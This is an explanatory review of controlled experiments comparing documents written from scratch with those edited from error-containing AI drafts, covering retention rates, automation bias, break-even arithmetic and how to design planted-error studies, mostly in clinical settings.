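# Writing from scratch or editing a flawed AI draft: what controlled experiments show about errors in the final document

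## The question and the comparisons that can answer it

Many professionals now edit drafts written by AI instead of writing from scratch. These drafts can contain mistakes, and editors miss some of them. People who write from scratch make mistakes too. To find out which method leaves fewer errors in the finished document, researchers have to count errors in both kinds of document, but they often count them in only one.

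Suppose a patient asks a doctor through the clinic's online portal how long to take an antibiotic. Software has drafted a reply that is correct except that it gives the course as ten days instead of the seven the doctor prescribed. The doctor can edit the draft or write a new reply from scratch. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 16-week study in a Dutch-speaking setting, 100 clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages and from a blank reply for the rest.

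### Kinds of error and how to count them

A *seeded error* is one that experimenters put in the draft on purpose, such as changing "seven" to "ten", to see who notices. A *natural error* is one that the language model made itself and graders found afterwards. Experimenters know every seeded error in a draft, but graders may have missed some of the natural ones.

*Error prevalence* is the share of drafts, or of statements, that contain an error. In the doctor's draft, one sentence in five is wrong. Prevalence may differ between the drafts people choose to edit and all drafts, because clinicians discard some of the bad ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports a related measure, errors per draft. An automated checker found 0.27 in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. The discarded drafts more often had conspicuous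 faults, such as the wrong patient's name in the greeting. A few subtle clinical errors, such as failing to escalate a case that needed it, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used.

The *retention rate* is the share of a draft's errors that are still in the final document after editing. If 20 doctors edit the antibiotic reply and eight send it with "ten days" still in it, the retention rate is 40%. An *introduced error* is one that the editor adds, for example when a doctor corrects the "ten" but changes the correct date of the follow-up visit to a wrong one.

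The wrong number of days is a *commission error*, a false statement in the text. An *omission* is something the document should include but does not, such as a warning to the patient to call if a rash appears. Omissions are harder to catch because, as the review *For the record* points out, the editor has to recognise what is absent. Unaided writers also leave things out. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 AI-drafted discharge notes and found six omissions. They then checked the notes that six emergency physicians had written unaided for the same six cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item.

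An arm is one of the conditions in an experiment. In the *unassisted arm*, doctors get the patient's question and a blank reply. In the *clean-draft arm*, they get the same draft with "seven days" in it. The *net error difference* is the average number of errors in final documents edited from a draft minus the average number in documents written unassisted. If edited replies average 0.3 errors and unassisted replies 0.2, the difference is +0.1, which means editing has left the replies worse. The count for edited documents includes both retained and introduced errors.

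### Four comparisons

Researchers make four different comparisons with material like this, and it is easy to take the result of one for the result of another.

**Edited draft against unassisted writing.** Some doctors get the flawed draft, others get a blank reply, and graders count every error in what each group sends. Only this comparison gives the net difference in errors, and so only it can show whether editing lowers the net quality of the final document. Song and colleagues ran a version with natural errors. Their six physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases and then, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. Attending physicians who did not know how each note was written graded correctness from 1 to 5, and gave the edited notes an average of 4.38, against 4.20 for the unassisted ones. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the worry that editing lowers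 quality. The physicians had already worked through every case before they saw a draft. And when the researchers kept only each grader's first 50 evaluations, so that no grader saw the same draft twice, the gap shrank to 4.75 against 4.69, which is well within chance.

**Flawed draft against clean draft.** Every doctor gets a draft, and the drafts differ only in the number of days. The difference between the groups' results is the harm the error does when people work from drafts. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a similar trial that used advice instead of drafts. All 44 physicians got a language model's suggestions on six cases. One group, for whom the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, reasoned less accurately. Nobody worked without the model, so the trial doesn't show whether the misled physicians did better or worse than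 they would have alone.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of an effect. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students each prescribed for nine invented patients, three with no computer alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect alerts. Every case had one dangerous prescription planted in it. The students made 320 errors without alerts, 132 with correct alerts and 597 with incorrect alerts, or about 0.9, 0.4 and 1.7 per case. Incorrect alerts therefore led to four and a half times as many errors as correct alerts, but not quite twice as many as no alerts. Alerts differ from drafts, and the incorrect alerts failed in every case, which no hospital would tolerate, but the three-way design is still the one to copy.

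**Comparing the edited draft with the unedited draft** shows how much the doctor's review reduces errors. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors, from 63.6% to 7.8%, after people reviewed notes that speech-recognition software had produced. That drop doesn't prove that editing is safe, because it doesn't show how many errors the same clinicians would have made without the software.

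Editing can also fail to improve a draft that was good to begin with. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the edited notes scored higher for correctness than what the physicians wrote alone, but slightly lower than the unedited drafts, which scored 4.45 (although this gap, too, disappeared in the analysis of first evaluations). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. Only about a tenth of those results came from tasks in which people created something open-ended, such as a text, and the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the averages are a poor guide to editing today's drafts. They do show that whether the combination helps depends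 on the baseline it is compared with.

Some experiments **compare one way of editing with another**, so every participant edits. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 129 students judged eight AI writing suggestions, some with deliberate flaws, and about half the students had to justify each decision in writing. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) compared two groups with different mental models of a writing assistant that inserted spelling and grammar errors into their cover letters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the researchers planted errors in an AI tool's plans, and every participant had to press the button that called up the tool. Designs like these can show that one way of editing catches more errors than another, but not whether the better way leaves fewer errors than writing from scratch.

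### Errors, quality and time

The antibiotic reply could be warmer and clearer than one the doctor would have typed, be sent in half the time, and still give the wrong number of days. Factual errors, graded quality and time are separate outcomes, so measuring one in an experiment does not tell us the effect on the others.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, came close to reproducing the doctor's choice. Six radiation oncologists answered messages from invented cancer patients, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The oncologists felt that the draft made them more efficient in 120 of 156 assessments. In 11 they judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death, mostly because it misjudged how urgent the patient's situation was. The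 experiment compared writing with editing, but the researchers did not count the errors left in the edited replies, so it can't show which method leaves fewer errors.

Differences in length make error counts harder to compare. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, and their edited replies averaged 160. A text nearly five times as long contains more statements that could be wrong, so edited replies might have more errors per document but fewer per statement. Which measure matters more depends on how the text is used. Errors per document matter in replies to patients because one wrong instruction can harm a patient even if the rest of the reply is accurate.

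Quality grades are an imprecise substitute for counting errors. The three graders in the study by Song and colleagues agreed less about correctness than about anything else they scored. The intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.39 for correctness and 0.62 for conciseness. One of the AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, and the least experienced left it in. An average grade of 4.38 does not show whether such an error remains. Time is the easiest outcome to measure, and it clearly fell, from a median of 69.5 seconds per note to 32. This does not show whether half a minute is enough to check a note.

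### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A doctor shows it by sending "ten days" when the prescription open in the next window is for seven. The idea comes from aviation research, where psychologists suspected that people would watch their instruments less carefully once a computer was monitoring them too. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, put 80 students in front of a simulated cockpit, half of them with an aid that announced events needing a response. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right. Yet over all 100 events, students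 with the aid responded correctly more often, 88.67 times against 83.68. Looking only at the events where the aid failed would have hidden this benefit. (Skitka calls a missed event an "omission error" and a wrongly followed instruction a "commission error". Applied to documents, these terms describe the text rather than a person's actions.) Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the evidence on complacency, the slack monitoring that sets in when people have several tasks at once, and found it in experts as well as beginners.

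*Anchoring* is the tendency for a final version to stay close to the first one, even when the writer is free to depart from it. Tversky and Kahneman described it for numbers in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), where people started from whatever value was at hand and adjusted too little. In their best-known experiment, people who had watched a wheel stop at 65 estimated an unrelated percentage at 45, while people whose wheel stopped at 10 estimated it at 25. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in prose in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*. They asked 81 people to write personal texts such as wedding vows, some unaided and some by editing an AI draft until it sounded like them. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, but the results were still much closer to the model's style than to what the same people wrote alone. *Incentives Shape How Humans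 Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) likewise found that AI-assisted texts were more similar to one another than unaided ones on most measures, even after participants had heavily reworked the first draft.

Keeping a draft's style doesn't mean keeping its factual errors, and a sentence may survive editing because it was fine. The study by Chen and colleagues is more worrying because the medical content of oncologists' replies changed when they worked from drafts. Oncologists writing on their own agreed poorly with one another about what to tell a patient. When they edited drafts, they agreed far more, and the content of their edited replies was statistically indistinguishable from that of the drafts. The drafts were also less likely than the oncologists' own replies to tell the patient to come in. Chen and colleagues suspect both automation bias and anchoring, but their data cannot separate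 the two. In the antibiotic case, automation bias would roughly mean leaving the "ten" in place, while anchoring would mean fixing the "ten" but never thinking to add the warning about a rash, because the draft already looks like a complete reply. Either effect might also occur with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* quotes the researcher Renée Richardson Gosline's finding that people fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it could be wrong.

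### Seeded errors together with an unassisted arm

Few experiments have both planted errors and a group that writes unassisted. Lyell and colleagues included both, but they tested alerts instead of drafts. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted errors in drafted reports, but their comparison group edited a standard template instead of writing from scratch. An experiment on primary care doctors' messages had planted errors but no unassisted group. The studies of oncologists and emergency physicians did include unassisted writing, but only naturally occurring errors.

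The work of scoring is probably part of the reason. Experimenters who plant errors in a draft can score the edited reply by looking for those errors. An unassisted reply has no planted errors, so someone has to check every statement in it, and a fair comparison requires the same check of every edited reply. Most of the evidence therefore comes from two kinds of study. Some measure the share of a draft's errors that remain after editing, but have nobody write without a draft. Others compare edited with unassisted writing, but don't control how many errors the drafts contain.

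## When editing leaves more errors than writing: the arithmetic

Four quantities decide which method leaves fewer errors. Let *d* be the average number of errors in a draft, *r* the retention rate, *a* the average number of introduced errors, and *w* the average number of errors in an unassisted document. Editing leaves *d* × *r* of the draft's errors in place and adds *a* new ones, so the net error difference is

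*d* × *r* + *a* − *w*

Editing is worse whenever this is above zero. The 0.3 errors per edited antibiotic reply, against 0.2 per unassisted one, could arise if the drafts averaged 0.5 errors and the doctors left half of them in (0.25) and added 0.05 of their own. Setting the difference to zero and solving for *r* gives the break-even retention rate:

break-even *r* = (*w* − *a*) / *d*

Here it is (0.2 − 0.05) / 0.5, or 30%. The doctors left 50%, so they would have done better with a blank reply.

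If the drafts averaged fewer than 0.15 errors, the break-even rate would be above 100%, so editing would leave fewer errors than writing from scratch even if the doctors corrected nothing. Editing would leave more errors, however well the doctors checked the drafts, if they introduced more than 0.2 errors per reply, because the break-even rate would then be negative. The same formula gives the number of errors a draft can contain before editing it becomes worse than writing from scratch. For someone who leaves two thirds of a draft's errors and adds none, that limit is one and a half times the number of errors in their own writing.

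Theoretical models of checking use much the same arithmetic. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) multiplies the AI system's error rate by the chance that a person misses the error. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does the same, and separately defines "excess escaped defects" as the share of assisted work with an error minus the share of unaided work with one. Neither model of checking includes errors that the checker introduces. Leaving them out favours editing, because any *a* above zero lowers the break-even rate.

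### Two worked examples

Acosta and colleagues planted one to three errors in half of their drafted radiology reports. If one, two and three were equally likely, the flawed drafts averaged two errors and all the drafts averaged one, so *d* is about 1. Reports that the same readers built from a standard template had 0.38 clinically significant errors each, which can stand in for *w*. If *a* is zero, editing leaves more errors than writing only if more than 38% of the planted errors remain. The edited reports had 0.27 errors each, so on these assumptions the readers left at most 27% of the planted errors.

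The calculation assumes that every planted error was clinically significant. The assessor counted only significant errors in the final reports, but nobody graded the planted errors for significance. If half of them were trivial, *d* is 0.5 and the break-even rate doubles to 76%. The estimate of *w* is also imprecise because it comes from 29 reports. Its rough 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.66, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from 10% to 66% even if *d* is exactly 1.

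The second example has no value for *w*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment on doctors' messages by Biro and colleagues, in which 4 of 18 drafts were flawed and the doctors missed about two thirds of the flawed ones. That gives 4/18 × 2/3, or roughly 0.15 flawed replies per message, about one in seven. Editing was worse if these doctors would have sent flawed replies less often than that when writing by themselves. The figure depends on the researchers' choice of four flawed drafts as much as on the doctors, so it doesn't show that editing was worse, even though one in seven seems high for a short message. If only one of the 18 drafts had been flawed and the doctors had missed errors at the same rate, the figure would have been one in 27.

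### Why the net result need not carry over to practice

Experimenters who plant errors choose *d*, the average number of errors per draft, and that choice can decide whether editing comes out better or worse than writing from scratch. Suppose radiologists make 0.38 errors per report without a draft, and when editing they leave half of all planted errors and introduce none. If every draft contains one planted error, editing leaves 0.5 errors per report, which is 0.12 more than writing from scratch. If only every second draft contains one, editing leaves 0.25, which is 0.13 fewer, although the radiologists are equally careful in both experiments.

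The retention rate is more likely to carry over to real drafts, because it is a share of whatever errors are present. A hospital could take *r* from a planted-error experiment, measure *d* by auditing its own drafts and *w* by auditing notes that its staff wrote unassisted, and combine these with an estimate of *a*. A planted-error experiment alone cannot show how often editing lowers quality in practice, because it doesn't measure how often real drafts are wrong.

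Even *r* may change when the errors are natural rather than planted. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on a system that turns questions into database queries. The checks blocked every flawed answer for four kinds of planted error and 70% to 90% for the other kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system produced by itself. The gap may be smaller for human editors, because these were software checks and the planted errors came from the checklist they were built around. A researcher who plants mostly conspicuous errors will also get a low retention rate. When Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, it caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of wrong figure. The swapped figures were probably easier to catch because the same number then appeared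 twice in the draft.

The net error difference is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual documents editing made worse. Suppose doctors answering the same 100 messages would make errors in 30 replies when editing AI drafts and in 20 when writing unaided. If the 20 messages are all among the 30, editing causes errors in 10 replies and prevents none. If the two sets don't overlap, it causes errors in 30 and prevents them in 20. Nobody can tell how much the sets overlap, because each message gets only one reply. Lijo makes the same point about time. In data on 246 programming tasks from the research group METR, AI tools slowed developers on average, but the data are consistent with the tools having saved time on as few as 3% of tasks or as many as 82%.

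### Serious errors and missing facts

Counting errors gives a misspelt name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. Weighting them by severity means multiplying the number of errors of each kind by the harm that kind could do, then adding the results. Each kind has its own *d*, *r*, *a* and *w*, and therefore its own break-even rate, so a single overall rate can hide large differences between kinds.

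*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports naturally occurring errors to which this arithmetic can be applied. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, used the hospital records of 256 patients with acute poisoning to write the note that a senior physician writes after first seeing the patient on the ward. Three emergency physicians, who did not know which notes the models had written, counted the errors in the models' notes and in the physicians' original notes. Nobody edited the models' notes, so the study supplies *d* and *w* but not *r*. The break-even rates below assume that editors introduce no errors.

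| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians | Break-even *r*, GPT-5.1 | Break-even *r*, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors per note | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 | 60% | 54% |
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 | 47% | 42% |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 68% | 62% |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | over 100% | over 100% |
| Notes with potential for permanent harm or worse | 5 of 256 | 8 of 256 | 2 of 256 | 40% | 25% |

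Fabrications, the errors people most associate with language models, are the smallest problem here. The models fabricated details about as often as the physicians recorded events that had not happened, so an editor who caught no fabrications would roughly break even. Omissions, which are harder to catch, have the lowest break-even rate of the three types. The break-even rate is higher for the most harmful notes, where an editor would have to fix more than three quarters of DeepSeek's to do better than the physicians. That last row depends on very few cases, though. One more harmful note from the physicians would have raised GPT-5.1's break-even rate from 40% to 60%.

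Some drafts instead supply facts that the writer would have left out. For omissions, *w* is then high and *d* is low, so editing can leave fewer errors overall than writing from scratch, even if the editor misses some false statements. The emergency discharge notes in the experiment by Song and colleagues are an example. Graders scored completeness at 4.03 out of 5 for notes that physicians wrote unaided, 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.23 for the edited ones.

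The break-even rate also applies to single items. For the items missing from those drafts, it is 58%, the share of unaided notes that also lacked them. Song and colleagues did not report how often physicians added these items when editing. Presumably no physician writing unaided would have made up the splint that nobody had applied, so *w* and the break-even rate for that item are both zero. Because one physician left the splint in, editing produced more errors than writing on that item.

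Editing may still be worthwhile when it leaves more errors, if it saves enough time. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task to get a "break-even defect cost". If editing an antibiotic reply saves two minutes and adds 0.1 errors, it saves time overall only when an error takes less than 20 minutes to fix. This calculation is reasonable for a wrong room number, but not for a wrong dose, which could harm the patient.

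### What better models change

Better models lower *d*. If nothing else changed, the errors left after editing would fall in proportion, and editing would eventually leave fewer errors than writing from scratch. But people tend to miss a larger share of things they rarely see, so *r* may rise as *d* falls. Retained errors will still decrease if *d* falls by a larger factor than *r* rises. For example, if errors become ten times rarer and editors miss twice as large a share of them, final documents will contain a fifth as many retained errors as before.

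Studies of people searching images for rare targets suggest that the gain from having fewer targets usually outweighs the loss from missing a larger share of them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed radiologists the same 50 breast cancers in two settings. The radiologists missed 12% in a test session where half the mammograms showed cancer, and 30% in their normal work, where about 1% did. They therefore missed 6 cancers per 100 mammograms in the test and 0.3 in the clinic, though Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than the number of cancers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the same drop, from 50% to 1%, quadrupled the miss rate, so missed targets per bag still fell more than twelvefold. Student volunteers in a study by Epping, Caplin and colleagues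 (2026), *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, missed 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when one cell in ten was cancerous, so their miss rate could at most double, however rare the cancerous cells became.

Editors, unlike people in most search experiments, also decide how long to check, and they may check less when they expect fewer errors. In Lijo's model, this reduction in checking exactly cancels the benefit of a better draft. A worker checks a draft until the chance that it still contains an error is too small to justify another minute. This threshold depends on how long errors take to find and fix and how much time a missed error wastes, but not on the draft's initial quality. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, and a missed one wastes ten hours. The threshold is then 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts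 have an error, the worker checks each for 12 minutes and misses 8.5% of the errors. If 2% do, the worker checks each for four minutes and misses 42%. In both cases, 0.85% of the final documents contain an error. A better AI model therefore saves time but leaves just as many errors in the final documents, until the error rate of its drafts falls below the threshold and workers stop checking.

Editing can also leave more errors than writing. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who wants to complete as many successful projects as possible in a fixed number of hours. In the model, when the worker chooses the best amount of review for that goal, a larger share of projects fails as the AI system improves, up to the point where the worker stops reviewing. Suppose setting up a project takes one unit of time, and one unit of review catches 63% of errors.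 Without AI help, the worker spends 1.15 units on each project after setup, and 32% of projects fail. With an AI system that fails 61% of the time, the worker cuts review to 0.36 units and misses 70% of the failures, so 42% of projects fail. Here *d* × *r* exceeds *w*, even though the worker judges the system's ability correctly. The worker still completes a third more successful projects per hour. If the worker overrates the system, review falls further, and over some range a better system reduces even the total number of successes.

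Lijo tested how overrating drafts affects review, using AI reviewers rather than people. When 30% of drafts had an error but the reviewer was told that only 3% did, it left 75% of the errors in, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

The way people are paid can also discourage checking. Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer rewards only accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer, because a worker who checks nothing is still nearly always right. They propose planting known errors in some tasks and paying a bonus for catching them.

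These models all describe calculating workers, and real editors may be more conscientious or lazier. But an editor can't leave in more errors than the draft contains, so once *d* + *a* is below *w*, editing leaves fewer errors than writing, however little attention the editor pays. Some drafts may already be that good. The model that drafted Lijo's financial briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 drafts without an error. When drafts have so few errors, editors may introduce more errors than they fail to remove.

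## How to build an experiment with planted errors

To compare editing with writing in doctors' replies, researchers need invented or past cases, so that no wrong advice reaches a patient. Each case needs the patient's message, the relevant part of the medical record and a draft whose errors the researchers know. They must also decide who gets which draft, what to tell the doctors, and how to count errors fairly in both edited replies and those written from scratch.

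### Choosing the arms

The full design has four arms. Doctors write from scratch in the first, edit a clean draft in the second, and edit a flawed draft in the third. In the fourth, they edit the same flawed draft, but the researchers tell them that a colleague wrote it.

The unassisted arm should match how people work without AI. Veeva's *LLM assisted vs manual writing for clinical documentation* describes a registered trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which ophthalmologists either edit an AI draft or write the document from scratch. Acosta and colleagues gave their comparison group a template, which is realistic because radiologists normally start from one, but a template is itself a kind of draft. Theirs describes every organ as normal, so a radiologist who overlooks fluid around a lung leaves in a sentence saying there is none.

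The clean-draft arm shows how many errors people make when the draft has nothing wrong with it, including any correct statements they change to wrong ones. It also lets researchers work out the result for better or worse sets of drafts. Let *w*, *c* and *f* be the average number of errors per reply in the unassisted, clean-draft and flawed-draft arms. If a share *p* of drafts is flawed, edited replies average *pf* + (1 − *p*)*c* errors. That equals the unassisted average when

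*p* = (*w* − *c*) / (*f* − *c*)

If documents average 0.2 errors when written from scratch, 0.05 when edited from a clean draft and 0.55 when edited from a flawed one, editing leaves more errors than writing once more than 30% of drafts are flawed. This calculation assumes that doctors check just as carefully whether flawed drafts are common or rare, so it is most reliable when the share of flawed drafts is close to that in the experiment.

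The arm that labels the draft as a colleague's tests whether people leave errors in because they trust AI or because they trust drafts in general. Researchers disagree about whether bad advice from AI does more damage than the same advice from a person. The drafts must be identical except for the label, because the text and the label both affect editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) varied both the source of a text and whether editors knew it. Among editors with at least a master's degree, restructuring made up 38% of the changes to AI text when they didn't know its source and 22% when they did.

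The errors must also be ones a colleague could plausibly make. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, classified 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei. In 49, the writer had picked the wrong character with the right pronunciation, changed the number of digits in a figure, or given the wrong unit or period. The researchers found only one such error in 620 false language-model answers from two collections. Wrong names, and wrong numbers with the right number of digits, occur in both human and AI text, so they can be planted in a draft labelled as either.

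### Writing the errors

Writing errors by hand gives researchers the most control. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, which gave graders a record of what to look for. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. An experiment on editing should not select errors this way, because choosing errors that reviewers miss inflates the retention rate.

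Language models can produce errors faster than people can. The most detailed method comes from radiology. In *ReXErr*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to alter chest X-ray reports. Working with three radiologists, they defined 12 kinds of error, such as a false finding, a changed location, an invented medical device or a typing mistake. Software searches each report for keywords to see which errors are possible. For example, a device's position can be changed only if the report mentions a device. The software then draws three kinds, usually one that alters an existing detail, one that adds or denies a finding, and one that affects the language. GPT-4o rewrites the report using instructions for those three. In one example, it changed a breathing tube's distance above the point where the windpipe divides, from 4.3 centimetres to 4.3 millimetres.

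Rao and colleagues wanted data for training software to correct reports, and an experiment on editing would need to adapt their method in several ways:

- The number of errors isn't fixed. The prompt tells GPT-4o to put an error in every sentence if it can, and one published example has changes in five sentences.
- Nearly every report gets a fault of language, such as "know focal consolidation" for "no focal consolidation". A slip like that could put an editor on guard against the medical errors.
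- Some errors contradict the rest of the report. The summary of the report with the breathing tube still gives the distance in centimetres, so a reader could spot the error without looking at the X-ray. Iwamoto and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test material by replacing every occurrence of a name or number.

In *MedAutoCorrect*, Asiimwe, Surís and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to alter chest X-ray reports "while maintaining a plausible and professional tone". One altered report describes a "gastro-cardiomediastinal silhouette", which is not a part of the body. A clinician who reviewed 100 of the altered reports judged 83 plausible and 17 implausible, so researchers should expect to discard some of what a model produces. The team planted only four of the six kinds of error in the list they worked from, leaving out the two kinds of omission. An experiment with the same gap would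 probably underestimate the retention rate, because omissions are harder to catch.

Simpler errors are easier to control. *From Use to Oversight* used a model to rewrite two of every five writing suggestions to include one spelling or grammar mistake near the start. The researchers revised the prompt in pilot tests until it reliably produced exactly one mistake. They chose language errors because people rarely disagree about them. However, whether a writer notices a grammatical mistake is weak evidence of whether a doctor would notice a wrong dose.

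Researchers can also lead a model to make its own mistakes. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) instructed the model to insert subtle factual errors. A less direct way is to withhold information. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for detecting false statements by language models, describes a collection of errors made by asking models questions without the text needed to answer them. For the antibiotic reply, researchers could hide the prescription from the model but show it to the doctor, and keep the drafts in which the model guessed wrong. These errors are the model's own, but too many of them will be the kind caused by missing information.

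### Sorting the errors

Before the experiment starts, researchers should classify every error by type, severity and whether participants could detect it from the supplied documents. For severity, they could use the scale from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in which physicians rated errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5 by the harm they could do if uncorrected. Rating the errors in advance prevents raters from treating an error as trivial because many participants missed it.

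How to interpret a missed error depends on whether the source documents reveal it. If the draft says ten days and the prescription in the file says seven, a doctor can catch the error by comparing two lines. A false statement that the patient has asthma is harder to check when the record never mentions asthma, because the doctor has to read the whole record to confirm that it isn't there. If the file doesn't include the prescription, the doctor can't know that "ten" is wrong. Leaving it in is then not automation bias, which requires available evidence, and the retention rate would mostly measure how much information the researchers withheld.

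Each type of error should appear in several cases. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the AI system's plan had a wrong step in one task, a missing step in another and irrelevant steps in a third. If participants overlooked the missing step more often than the other errors, the reason could be the type of error or the meeting minutes used in that task.

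### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that checks citations, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the false citations that the researchers had made by altering real ones, but only 66% of those that a language model had generated. People may not show the same gap, but an altered detail in an otherwise correct text could stand out to them too.

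Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that the bugs their contractors inserted were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than bugs ChatGPT had produced by itself. That comparison is biased, however, because the natural set included only bugs that somebody had already caught.

Experts can rate planted errors as plausible even when they differ from real ones. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, had two annotators rate 401 faulty programs without knowing whether a student or a model had written each one. The model's errors scored 4.27 out of 5 for plausibility, and the students' real errors scored 3.78. The model's errors were cleaner and closer to textbook mistakes. So even if a clinician had found all 100 of the altered X-ray reports plausible,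 the errors in them could still be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

The best safeguard is to plant some natural errors as well. Researchers can audit real drafts, copy the errors they find into the experimental drafts, and report the retention rate separately for copied and invented errors. If the rates are close, the invented errors are probably a reasonable substitute. But copied errors are also biased, because they include only those the auditors noticed.

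### Checking the errors and setting their prevalence

Specialists who had no part in writing the errors should read each draft alongside the record, list everything wrong with it, and then see the researchers' list. Errors that they missed but accept once they see them are valid and probably difficult, while any they dispute should be removed. This check is especially necessary with automatic replacement, because the new word may mean the same as the old one. Iwamoto and colleagues had to filter out about a fifth of some of their replacements for this reason, as when one Japanese word for Europe replaced another. The specialists should read the clean drafts just as closely, since a model may have left natural errors in them.

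Planting errors in many drafts gives each participant more chances to miss one, so the experiment needs fewer participants and costs less. Acosta and colleagues planted errors in half of their drafts, and the experiment on AI plans had them in three tasks out of five. But people who see that many errors soon learn to distrust the drafts. It is better to base the error rate on an audit of drafts like those in the experiment. The audit by Song and colleagues found about one error for every seven drafts. At that rate, a doctor who edits 20 drafts will see about three flawed ones.

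### Assigning and instructing participants

In a crossover design, each person works in more than one arm, so a careless doctor adds errors to both sides of the comparison. In the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, each of the three readers reported on 20 chest scans, half with drafts and half with the template. In a crossover, though, a reader who catches one planted error may be more suspicious of every later draft. Assigning each person to a single arm avoids this but requires more people. A reasonable compromise is to randomize the order, never show anyone the same case twice, and check whether the result holds for the drafts people saw first. Each participant should see the same label on every draft, because a doctor who gets some drafts "from the AI system" and others "from a colleague" will probably guess what the researchers are testing.

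Telling participants that the drafts contain errors makes them proofread rather than edit as they normally would. The retention rate then measures how many errors they leave when they are searching for them, which is probably close to the lowest rate they can achieve. In ordinary work, they also have to decide whether a draft needs checking. The instructions should therefore match those a clinic would give, for instance that the doctor is responsible for the reply.

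Other parts of a design can prompt participants to look for errors even if no one tells them to. Acosta and colleagues highlighted every abnormal finding in their drafts, correct or not, which drew attention to invented findings but not to missing ones. Participants in the experiment on AI plans could earn a bonus for good feedback on the AI system's output. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, apparently the trial that Sánchez describes, had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. To measure a warning's effect, researchers can give it to a random half of the participants.

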